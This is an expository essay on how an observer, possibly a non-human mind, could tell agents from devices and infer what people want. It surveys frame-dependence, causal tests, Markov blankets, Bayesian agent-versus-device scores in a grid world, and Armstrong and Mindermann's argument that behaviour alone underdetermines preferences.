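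### The case that agency depends on a reference frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that judging any of the four conditions requires first choosing a reference frame. The frame consists of a boundary, a set of variables, a rule for what counts as having a goal, and a rule for what counts as adapting.

One example of an unclear boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person uses a stick to act on things or feel their way around, an observer could reasonably count the stick as part of the person or of the surroundings. The same is true of a phone.

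To find the source of an action, an observer has to decide which causes to include. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the source seems to be the ball and its operator rather than the wall, because the energy came from them. But an observer who had recorded only the wall and the rubble could attribute the fall only to the wall.

Goals are even easier to find. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who infer goals from behavior have known since the late 1990s that a reward that is always zero fits every possible system, because it makes no action better than any other. Ruling out such goals takes some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

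Whether a system adapts also depends on which changes count. A thermostat turns the heat on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. It adapts if any change in output is enough, but not if its rule has to change, because it follows the same rule all year.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument, without a formal proof or a mathematical definition of a frame. The argument shows that an observer has several options at each step, but calling the choice "arbitrary" suggests that the options are equally good, which is a much stronger claim. The examples also vary in how much they threaten humans' status as agents. Counting the stick as part of the agent moves the agent's edge by about a meter, but there is an agent either way. The thermostat and the wall can lose their status as agents, but they were already doubtful cases.

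### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its behavior if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a plug made for it, but the rock is not an agent by this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Suppose a woman enters her office building through one of two doors. The left door leads to the west corridor and the right door to the east corridor, where her office is, so she takes the right door. The test has four steps:

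1. Choose the variables. Here they are the door she takes, the corridor she ends up in, and whether she reaches her office. A rule governs each one: her way of choosing, the building's layout, and the office's location.
2. Change one rule at a time and let her learn about the change. If the office moves to the west corridor, she switches to the left door. If the office stays put but the two corridors trade places, she also switches.
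3. Separate ends from means. Give the office an entrance on each corridor, then swap the corridors again. This time she doesn't change doors, so the corridor mattered to her only as a way to reach the office.
4. Check that she was responding to the effects of her choice. If both doors open onto the same corridor, moving the office no longer affects which door she takes.

The test therefore labels the door as a decision and reaching the office as its goal. Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse on ice, which goes the way it chooses 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with 90 percent probability and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the cheese is instead on the left with 90 percent probability, these two results are reversed,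 and a mouse that has learned this will go left.

The result depends on which variables the observer includes, even when the woman's behavior stays the same. If the observer leaves out the office, the test identifies being in the east corridor as her goal. If the observer leaves out the door but keeps the office, the test identifies the corridor as her decision. If the observer records only which door she takes and the reading on a counter that logs each opening, the test finds no agent, because nothing in the model adapts to anything else. She would keep using the same door even if the counter were rewired to log the doors the wrong way around. A mind that tracked a city through heat loss and door openings could miss its residents in the same way, even with perfectly accurate data.

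Whether something counts as an agent also depends on where its boundary is drawn. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on theirs but considers only the device, so it excludes thermostats. It also treats agency as a matter of degree and places humans at the top of all three of its scales, which cover how a system generates actions, models outcomes and adapts.

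Kenton and colleagues' test can also merge agents. When a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, it wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent. By the same logic, two parents who wanted only what was best for their child might count as one agent. The test can split a single AI program into two agents as well, when one part chooses actions and another scores them. A coarser model of the same program has only one agent, and Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate.

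They say that their method reliably classifies humans as agents, partly because it is easy to tell a person that the consequences of an action have changed. This is easy only for an observer who shares a language with the person. Other observers would have to let people find out by trial and error. The test also relies on experiments, so an observer that only watched would have to wait for such changes to happen without its intervention.

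### Markov blankets

Some researchers hope that statistics can locate boundaries without anyone having to choose them. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside, in the sense that once an observer knows the state of the blanket, learning about the outside reveals nothing more about the inside. In symbols:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

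*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) gives the cell as an intuitive example. It divides a blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. The neuroscientist Karl Friston thinks such blankets should form on their own, because in a world where things affect only their neighbors, distant things can influence each other only through whatever lies between them. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he argues that anything inside a blanket will appear to model its surroundings and act to preserve itself.

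Blankets seem to be nearly everywhere. When two pendulum clocks hang from the same beam, the beam is a blanket between them, so Kirchhoff and colleagues have to grant that the clocks carry out a simple form of the same process. *An Active Inference Account of Touch and Verbal Communication in Therapy* attributes blankets to cells, kidneys, whole people, organizations and nations. In *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a defender of Friston's theory goes further and argues that essentially all systems with enough variables have blankets. That protects the theory from critics who say that some interesting systems lack blankets, but it also means that having a blanket does not distinguish a person from a pendulum.

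Kirchhoff and colleagues respond that a system with a blanket is autonomous only if it can compare the likely results of different actions and choose among them. The requirement excludes the clocks, but it identifies agents by this adaptivity and uses the blanket only to mark where each one ends. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which offers a general theory of agency, likewise denies that having a blanket makes something alive or an agent.

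A blanket might not even mark the edge. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete for food and die. If a spot's boundary were a blanket, knowing the state of the boundary would remove any statistical link between the chemistry inside and just outside. Pearson measured that link in nats, a unit of information, with zero meaning no link:

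| What the observer knows | Link between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the boundary | 0.075 |
| Chemical concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |
| Flow of chemicals across the boundary | 0.130 |

Knowing the flow strengthened the link because the flow depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides. For a given flow, a higher concentration on one side implies a higher one on the other.

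A thicker boundary, about as wide as a spot's radius, worked much better and almost eliminated the link between the spot and everything beyond it. But Pearson also drew circles of the same size where there was no spot, and those needed an even thinner boundary. The separation was therefore a property of the chemical mixture, so any patch of it would have a blanket. These were simple spots in one computer model, and real cells may have thinner and more distinctive blankets, but anyone who claims that they do should run the same control.

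Critics also question what kind of thing a blanket is. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Baltieri, 2021) summarizes work that distinguishes blankets as a modeling tool from blankets as real boundaries in the world, and warns against confusing the two. A commentary on it, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) presents a practical method that lets blankets move and change, as the edges of flames and organisms do. This could help an unfamiliar mind pick out objects in its data, but those objects would include flames as well as people.

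### Whether observers with different frames could agree

Even if agency depends on a reference frame, it doesn't follow that a very different mind would be unlikely to see the agents that people see. Velocity also depends on a reference frame. If a passenger walks forward at 1 meter per second on a train moving at 30 meters per second, someone seated on the train measures the passenger's speed as 1 meter per second, while someone beside the track measures it as 31. Each can work out the other's figure, so the two measurements don't conflict.

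The choices and goals people attribute to an agent can depend on which variables they include in their model. Kenton and colleagues describe three people modeling how a thermometer gets made. One includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, and finds that the designer chose the blueprint to get correct readings. Another leaves out the blueprint and finds that someone chose the thermometer to get correct readings. The last leaves out the readings and finds that someone chose the blueprint to get that thermometer. All three are right, and knowing what each person left out explains why their answers differ. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to an observer's chosen variables and timescales, and it makes comparisons only where those choices match.

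The comparison with velocity is limited, though, because physicists have an exact rule for converting velocities between frames, while Abel and colleagues leave even the definition of an agent frame to future work. Converting a velocity also loses no information, but an observer who knows only about the door and its counter cannot work out that the woman wanted to reach her office. A mind with complete data on the city could work this out if it had a reason to look.

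Prediction could be a reason to choose one frame over another, because some frames predict far better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. Suppose the woman's office moves. An observer who treated her right hand as the agent would struggle to explain why it now reaches for the other door, since the explanation involves her eyes, her memory and an email she read that morning. Treating her whole body as the unit makes the change easy to predict. Including her phone helps if the email has arrived but she hasn't read it yet. Treating her employer as the unit helps with a different question, such as who will sit at her desk if she quits, which will probably be someone with similar skills.

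A capable mind would therefore have good reason to use several of these units. Individual people would probably be among them, because the parts of a body move together and respond together when circumstances change. But if the mind mostly needed to predict companies or cities, it might rarely model individual people. People already treat their own cells this way. Someone who has watched the film of the immune cell can see that the cell is pursuing something, but still thinks about immune cells only when sick.

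### Whether agency is a natural kind

AI safety researchers debated in 2026 whether agency is a natural kind. Skeptics compared it to personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that there is no deep fact about whether someone is the same person over time, only more basic facts that the idea of identity sums up. "Agent" might similarly sum up facts about how a system maintains a boundary, processes information and makes choices. This summary works well when people apply it to one another, but it could mislead them about AI.

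The skeptics worried mainly that people who treat agency as a natural kind also tend to assume it has an ideal form, which is to maximize a single consistent measure of value. Real people seem to fall short of that ideal. Someone might prefer being a good writer to being a bad one, and a good lawyer to a bad one, without ranking writing against law or finding them exactly equal. A standard argument holds that a series of trades can leave anyone with such gaps in their preferences worse off. But they can avoid this by refusing any trade that isn't a clear improvement, so the argument doesn't show that agents must become perfect maximizers. Still, an AI that held the ideal might decide that humans barely qualify as agents.

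Others replied that it depends on what a natural kind requires. If a category only has to be useful in science, a view associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, then agency qualifies as much as many biological categories do. Another reply was that evolution tends to produce goal-directed behavior in anything that can move, sense its surroundings and handle objects, and that training AI by reward does the same, so the pattern would exist whether or not anyone had a word for it.

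The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the skeptics agreed that agency is a useful and predictive concept, like money, weeds, temperature and species. But some of these concepts depend more on human interests than others. An alien would almost certainly need something like temperature, but it would have no use for the concept of a weed, which is a plant growing where a gardener doesn't want it.

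Agency resembles both temperature and weeds in some ways. The woman will switch doors when her office moves, whoever is watching and whatever they care about, so her responsiveness is more like temperature. How responsive something must be to count as an agent, and whether to include her phone as part of the agent, depend more on the observer's purposes, as does whether a plant counts as a weed. That leaves the thermostat's status open, but people adjust to changed consequences in so many situations that they would qualify as agents under almost any cutoff.

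## How an observer can test whether behavior is goal-directed

After deciding what to treat as one system, an observer can test whether it is an agent by checking whether a description that mentions goals predicts its behavior better than one that doesn't. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. The method formalizes Dennett's physical and intentional stances, and it uses only the system's behavior to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

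Three of Dennett's examples introduce the idea. A falling stone follows a parabola. Saying that it "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it takes that path and not another, so Newtonian physics describes it better. The thermostat is again a borderline case, because a rule and a goal describe it about equally briefly. The Go program AlphaGo includes a network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. The network is purely reactive, but describing it as a rule would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Describing a system by its goals can therefore make sense even if it does no planning.

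### Two rival descriptions

A device, in this method, is a system that the observer describes by a direct rule from inputs to outputs, with no mention of goals. To describe a system as an agent, the observer names a goal and assumes that the system usually does what best serves it. The observer doesn't know in advance which rule or which goal is right, so it considers many of each and takes a weighted average, called a mixture. If x stands for the inputs the system received and y for what it did, the device mixture is:

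M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d × d(y | x)

The sum runs over every rule d on the observer's list. The weight w_d is how plausible the observer found that rule beforehand, and d(y | x) is the probability the rule gives to the observed behavior. The agent mixture has the same form, with goals in place of rules:

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u × π_u(y | x)

Here u is a goal and π_u(y | x) is the probability that a system pursuing it would behave in the observed way. Orseau and colleagues treat "agent" and "device" as equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then gives:

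P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x))

If the behavior is nine times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture, the probability that the system is an agent is 90 percent.

Any particular long sequence of moves has a tiny probability under either description, so Orseau and colleagues report the negative log likelihood, −ln P. This number measures how long the sequence would be if it were encoded efficiently using that description. An efficient code uses short labels for likely events and long ones for unlikely events. An event with probability P needs about −log₂ P bits, so an event with a one-in-eight chance needs three. Natural logarithms give the same length in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. The better a description predicts a system, the shorter the code. If the two descriptions start with equal odds and one needs D nats more than the other,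 the odds against it are e^D to 1.

### Balloons, circles and walls

The team tried the method in a small grid with walls and four balloons, colored red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenter moved a triangle up, down, left or right. Under a device rule, the triangle's next move could depend only on its last move and on whether the next cell in that direction held a wall, an empty space or a particular balloon. A rule assigns one of four moves to each of these 24 possible situations, so there are 4²⁴ rules, or about 280 trillion. There were only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The observer allowed for occasional departures from any rule or goal.

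When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, describing its path took 18.16 nats if it was treated as a device and 11.31 if treated as an agent. The difference is 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940, so the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. The agent description is shorter because naming one of four balloons takes only ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and most moves then follow from the goal. The rest of its length comes from steps where two moves were equally good, and from not knowing beforehand how reliably the triangle would choose well.

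Running in circles gave the opposite result, with a negative log-probability (lower is better) of 18.01 as a device and 37.48 as an agent. These scores put the odds at more than 250 million to 1 in favor of the device description. It fits well because the observer can learn a rule from repetition. When a situation first comes up, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the walker makes the same move every time, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. A loop of four cells involves only four situations, so 24 steps around it would score about 17.7 in total. Assuming a goal didn't help predict the moves, because circling doesn't bring the walker closer to any balloon. Treating all 25 moves as random would have scored 34.7, so the agent description did worse than guessing.

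| Walk | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The slow walk to the blue balloon shows that an agent does not have to be efficient. The walker took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, yet the odds that it was an agent were almost 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

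The random walk shows a weakness in the method, which has no third option. Guessing every move with equal odds would have scored 138.6, so neither description captured any pattern, but the method still gave "device" a 92 percent probability. A result of "device" may therefore mean either that the behavior follows a simple rule or that neither description captured a pattern.

### A walker that changes its mind

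In the most revealing case, the walker headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it, and went to the green one instead. Orseau and colleagues calculated the cost of three descriptions of this walk:

| Description | Cost |
|---|---|
| Device | 64.49 |
| Agent with one fixed goal | 92.14 |
| Agent that may change goals | 30.30 |

An observer that allows only one goal has to pick a balloon and treat much of the walk as a mistake. If the goal was the green balloon, the walker spent the first part going the wrong way. If it was the other balloon, the walker gave up for no reason and then made one error after another. The fixed-goal description has a penalty 27.65 higher than the device description, which makes the odds about a trillion to one that the walker is a device.

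To allow for changes of goal, the team gave the walker a probability of 1/(t + 1) of dropping its current goal at step t, so a switch becomes less likely as the walk goes on. A switch at step 30 adds about ln 31 + ln 4, or 4.8 nats, to the description of the walk, for the switch itself and the choice of a new balloon. Allowing for switches that don't happen also lengthens the description of a walker that never switches, but by at most 3.9 nats over 50 steps. Even with these additions, the description of this walk became more than 60 nats shorter. The odds were now about 700 trillion to one that the walker was an agent.

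The walker behaved the same way in both calculations. An observer who assumes that agents never change their minds would be extremely confident in classifying it as a device. Watching for longer might not help, since each further change of mind would look like another long run of errors.

Allowing for goal changes works only if they are fairly rare. Each switch adds a penalty of 4.8 nats, while treating the walker as moving at random adds only 1.39 nats per step, so a walker that changed goals at every step would be better described as random. Orseau and colleagues took the idea from Baker and colleagues, who noted in their 2009 work on how people infer each other's goals that people often switch goals partway through.

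People are much more like this walker than like the one that went straight to its balloon. Someone may set out for the gym, get a call from her sister, and spend the evening with her instead. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) points out that people keep revising their goals as their surroundings, finances and societies change. People also respond to each other's choices. In one of the paper's examples, two mice compete for the same cheese, and the first sees the second move away from it. The second mouse might be bluffing, or it might just have a poor sense of smell. To work out what either mouse wants, an observer has to consider what each thinks the other is doing, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

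A mind could form too narrow an idea of an agent if the clearest agents it knew were systems like chess programs, whose goal never changes. It could then mistake a city full of people for complicated machinery, which would make its predictions worse. The device description of the walker scores 34 nats worse than the one that allows for changes of goal, because it predicts much less accurately. A capable mind that needed to predict individual people would have a strong reason to look for a better description, and allowing for an occasional change of goal is a small adjustment.

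### What a toy grid leaves out

The grid made the observer's job easy because the observer already had the map, the walker's possible moves, and the only four goals the walker might have. The device rules were also very limited, with a memory of only one move. A rule with a longer memory might have given a much lower figure than 64.49 for the goal-changing walk. The experimenters chose the paths to illustrate the method, so the results don't show how often it would be right about real systems. The team suggested comparing the method's verdicts with human judgments but didn't do so.

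An observer watching a person on a street would have no list of four goals to choose from, and it would have to decide how precisely to state any goal it considered. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a tennis player who may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. A mouse running toward cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score reflects only how well a particular formal model fits the system.

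They are right that the score depends on the model, but their examples mostly concern which goal a system has rather than whether it has one. A tennis player chasing a drop shot is much easier to predict as someone trying to win than as someone moving at random, however precisely the observer states the goal. Once an observer has chosen its lists of rules and goals, the behavior determines the odds, whatever answer the observer prefers.

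In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts behavior than chance does, without using a rival device description. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, it scores 0.19 nats. If it always does, it scores ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its movements just as well. The researchers note that a minus sign could mark such cases, but they leave it out for simplicity.

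*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes a similar comparison. It takes how likely a system's behavior would be if someone picked a goal at random and pursued it well, and divides that by how likely the behavior would be if someone picked it at random from all possible behaviors. Both measures can help researchers estimate how strongly an AI system pursues something. But because they compare goal pursuit with chance, a high score doesn't rule out that a simple rule would predict the system's behavior even better.

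### How computing power changes the comparison

The grid's device rules were simple enough to list. With unlimited computing power, an observer could consider every rule a computer program can carry out. Ray Solomonoff's method, a standard way to weigh these programs, gives a program L bits long a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. The difference between agents and devices then matters much less.

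This is because some of those programs are planners, which take a goal, work out which move would best serve it, and output that move. A planner maps inputs to outputs, so it qualifies as a device. An observer can therefore describe any agent as a device by attaching a planner to the agent's goal. If the planner takes 2,000 bits to write, the device description is at most about 2,000 bits longer than the agent description, however many moves the observer has watched, so the evidence that something is an agent can't grow past that limit.

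Counting computing time can restore the difference between the agent and device descriptions. A planner that looks ten moves ahead, with four options each time, has about a million sequences to compare, while a simple rule can look up its answer in one step. A speed prior gives less weight to programs that run slowly, as well as to long ones. A planner disguised as a device therefore loses weight because it runs slowly, and the agent description regains its advantage.

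Orseau and colleagues found that if the test penalizes devices for every calculation but doesn't penalize agents for planning, everything may start to look like an agent. As a possible correction, they suggest giving a goal ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. A ten-bit goal would then start with a weight of about one in a million instead of one in a thousand. They give no principle for choosing this amount, so an observer could make the correction larger or smaller and reach different verdicts in close cases.

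Ignoring the computation that agents need for planning also leaves out some of the observer's own work. To predict the walker as an agent, the observer has to work out the best route to each balloon. People find this easy with one another because they are already good at planning human activities. A mind with other strengths might find it easier to simulate the person's body, as Dennett's imagined Martians could. Orseau and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that the weights could depend on an observer's computing limits and prior knowledge. The same person could then count as an agent for one observer and a device for another, without either being wrong.

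### Looking for beliefs inside a system

All the methods so far depend on outward behavior. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this is circular. If behavior is the only evidence of agency, then agency ends up being defined as behaving in the right way, even though behavior can mislead an observer about what happens inside a system.

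Another approach does examine a system's internal states. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask whether an observer can consistently treat those states as beliefs. The observer assigns a belief to each state. Whenever new information changes the system's state, updating the old state's belief on that information by Bayes' rule must give the new state's belief.

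One of their examples is a machine that receives two signals, heads and tails, and records only d, the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer could treat it as trying to work out whether a coin lands heads two-thirds or one-third of the time, starting from even odds. Under Bayes' rule, each head should double the odds in favor of two-thirds, and each tail should halve them. The observer can therefore read d as odds of 2^d to 1, since each head raises d by one and each tail lowers it by one.

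This reading is consistent but not unique. The same machine can also be read as having beliefs about a coin that lands heads either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time, with odds of 3^d to 1, and the mechanism doesn't favor either reading. Even if someone had installed the machine at a door to count people going in and out, it would still be consistent to treat it as having beliefs about a coin, although the beliefs would be wrong. Virgo and colleagues accept this, because a mind can reason consistently from false assumptions.

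Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals and actions in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, because a system with beliefs might not act on them. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a problem in which someone has to choose actions without seeing the full situation. Under their definition, a system is an agent if an observer can consistently read its states as beliefs about the hidden part of such a problem and its actions are always the best ones given those beliefs.

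They construct such a system, a machine that stores one number between 0 and 1. It takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another when it is higher. If an observer interprets the number as the probability of a hidden condition, the machine solves a problem whose best solution has been known since 1978.

Biehl and Virgo contrast their approach with comparing predictions. Their observer must already know the machine's mechanism, which they admit is a strong assumption, and doesn't ask whether goals predict the machine better than the mechanism does. Their definition also requires an agent to apply Bayes' rule exactly and choose its actions perfectly. People do neither, so a mind that applied the definition strictly would probably not count them as agents unless it found some very contrived problem for them to be solving. Biehl and Virgo made these assumptions to get a precise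 definition. They don't claim that all agents meet them, and they expect different assumptions to lead to different kinds of agents.

### When everything can count as an agent

Contrived problems are easy to find. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that an observer can describe *every* system as pursuing some goal in an environment it believes it is in, although the description may be trivial. It also shows that any behavior without randomness is the single best way to pursue some goal. The observer only has to suppose that the system believes any other move would permanently end its chance of success. For example, the observer could describe the walker that ran in circles as an agent that believes this about stepping off its path.

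McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone hoping that some special kind of behavior sets agents apart. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether the method in *Agents and Devices* can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

As with Abel and colleagues' broken thermostat, finding *some* goal that fits a system is no evidence that it is an agent. This is less of a problem for a method that compares how complex the explanations are. A description of the circling walker's contrived goal has to spell out the circle, so it is about as long as the device rule it would replace. "Reach the magenta balloon" is short and predicts many moves that it doesn't mention. The method can tell the two goals apart as long as the observer restricts the list of goals or penalizes complicated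 ones. McGregor and colleagues agree that contrived goals would rarely, if ever, help to explain a real agent. They say their framework cannot yet identify the better descriptions, and they suspect that what makes a description better has to do with limits on an agent's thinking.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result for systems that keep something within bounds, such as a thermostat that holds a room between 19 and 25°C. An observer can interpret any system that succeeds at this as having and updating beliefs about its environment, although those beliefs may be trivial. The observer also decides which outcomes are good, so a different observer could attribute different aims and beliefs to the same system. But Virgo and colleagues do not think the choice is arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation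 possible exist in the system itself.

### Why behavior does not show what someone wants

An observer that recognized people as agents would still have to find out what they want. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns to act in ways that earn a reward. The inverse method starts with the actions and infers the reward. Orseau and colleagues use a version of it in the agent half of their calculation. Researchers usually assume that the observed person chooses well, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer both what someone wants and how they go wrong in pursuing it.

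Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behavior alone can't separate the two. They represent a person as a planner p, which stands for all their good and bad reasoning, and a reward function R, which stands for what they want. Together these produce the person's policy π, meaning what they would do in every situation:

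p(R) = π

The observer knows the policy π completely and wants to recover the reward R. But for any reward, some planner turns it into the same behavior, so the observer can't work out R from π alone, just as someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten can't work out the first one.

One of their examples is a poker game. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call, which means matching his bet so that they compare cards, or fold. She calls. She may want money and have judged her chances by the cards. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These aims are opposite in this hand, but both lead her to call.

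An observer might separate these explanations by watching Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann's general result is stronger, because it covers explanations that agree with the ordinary one in every possible situation. If Alice really is a fairly good player who wants money, her behavior also fits each of these:

- She wants nothing, and simply behaves this way.
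- She wants only to make exactly the moves she makes, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid making exactly those moves, and always chooses whatever she wants least.
- She wants to lose money, and her reasoning is reversed, so she always does what a fairly good player who wanted money would do.

Most people would reject all four explanations as absurdly complicated, but Armstrong and Mindermann find that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, doesn't help rule them out. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An observer can build any of the first three from Alice's behavior by adding a few short instructions, so in any reasonable programming language they are among the simplest explanations that fit. The fourth adds two minus signs to the ordinary explanation, one to what she wants and one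 to how she reasons, so it is about as simple as the original.

Penalizing explanations for computing time doesn't solve the problem either. If Alice wants nothing, she is in effect a device, and the program that produces her behavior needn't run any longer than it would if she wanted something. The speed prior separated agents from devices in Orseau and colleagues' scheme because the scheme didn't penalize agents for time spent planning. When Armstrong and Mindermann penalize the whole calculation, including both wants and reasoning, the explanation without wants is still among the least penalized.

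Every explanation on the list predicts the same moves, so the choice between them matters only if the observer wants to help Alice as well as predict her. An observer that settled on the last explanation would correctly predict everything she did at the table, but it would try to help her by arranging for her to go broke. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever policy a helper follows, there is some possible set of wants for which that policy would be at least half as bad as the worst mistake the helper could make.

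### Replies to Armstrong and Mindermann

Critics have focused on the claim that the ordinary explanation of a person is more complicated than the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but present it as a conjecture. They note that a full account of human bias would need a lot of detail. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational.

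Critics reply that this shows the ordinary explanation is complicated but doesn't show that a simpler one exists. Alice's behavior is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might work by representing what she wants and how she reasons. The explanation in which she wants nothing would then have to contain that program, and would be slightly longer.

They add that the same argument would also cast doubt on physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions. Someone could instead propose a single law stating that everything happens as it does, with no starting conditions. Few people take this as a reason to doubt that simplicity helps physicists find the real laws. Defenders answer that physicists are trying to predict events, which is like working out Alice's policy. Dividing that policy into wants and reasoning is an extra step that prediction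 doesn't require.

The critics have a good case against the conjecture, since nobody has shown that the ordinary explanation is far from the simplest. But even if they are right, the version with two minus signs is still a problem. It is longer than the ordinary explanation by at most those two signs, so preferring the simpler explanation gives very little protection against inferring the exact opposite of what someone wants.

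A more practical reply is that people say what they want, though the observer has to assume that they usually know what they want and tell the truth about it. Alice could tell the observer that she likes winning money, but talking is also behavior, and an Alice whose reasoning was reversed would say the same thing.

Examining Alice's brain might help. If it estimated her chances of winning from the cards and made her call whenever they were above 50 percent, she would seem to want the money. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possibility, but note that the observer would first have to know which brain activity stood for the cards and which for Bob's behavior.

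They propose adding assumptions that observation can't supply, about what people are likely to want and what roughly rational behavior looks like. They think people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes. They hope a few simple ones would be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data. An AI trained on human writing might already have learned these assumptions.

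A mind without that background would need another starting point, such as the assumption Dennett's space travelers made that natural selection gave a planet's inhabitants a desire for whatever keeps them alive. This would quickly rule out the possibility that Alice wants to starve. It would be less reliable about her other goals, because human goals differ from what natural selection favors, as when people use contraception.

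## Whether a mind that could predict people by physics would still see agents

An observer that chooses descriptions by how well they predict has a reason to treat people as agents only if no other description predicts as well with as little computation. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined observers who would have no such reason, and Dennett took up the case as an objection to his own view. Suppose Martians arrive who are so intelligent that people are to them what simple thermostats are to clever engineers. When they look at Wall Street, they see swarms of particles rather than brokers, buildings or bids. They can still calculate days ahead which ink marks will appear on the paper tape that records the closing Dow Jones average. They never think about beliefs or desires, because they can already predict everything from physics.

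The objection is awkward for Dennett because of his reason for denying that a lectern has beliefs. Anyone can suppose that a lectern wants above all to stay where it is, but Dennett disqualifies it because this predicts nothing that people didn't already know. With people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance often gives predictions that humans can't get in any other practical way. The Martians can get those predictions from physics, so by the same test people would not count as believers to them. Whether someone has beliefs would then depend on how clever the observer is, which Dennett thought intolerable.

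### What the Martians would miss

Dennett replies that the Martians could predict everything and still overlook something real. Suppose a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can calculate exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords will vibrate, but they may not see that the market would have reacted in much the same way if he had dialed with his other hand, worded the order differently, or had a colleague place it. Whether he thinks the company is about to fail, however, matters a great deal. Describing people in terms of beliefs and desires separates the differences that matter from those that don't.

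Orders for shares also pass the test that the thermostat failed, because people can place them in many ways that have little in common except what those people want. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* treats that test as a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between the thermostat and the stockbroker.

But the Martians could find out which differences matter without using the idea of belief. They could repeat their calculation with different finger movements and see that the share price comes out the same. With enough repetitions, they could list which changes affect the share price and which don't. They would lack only a reason to look for what the changes on each list have in common. The stockbroker example therefore shows that there is a pattern to find and that Martians who ignored it would understand the market less well, but it doesn't show that they would predict the market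 any worse.

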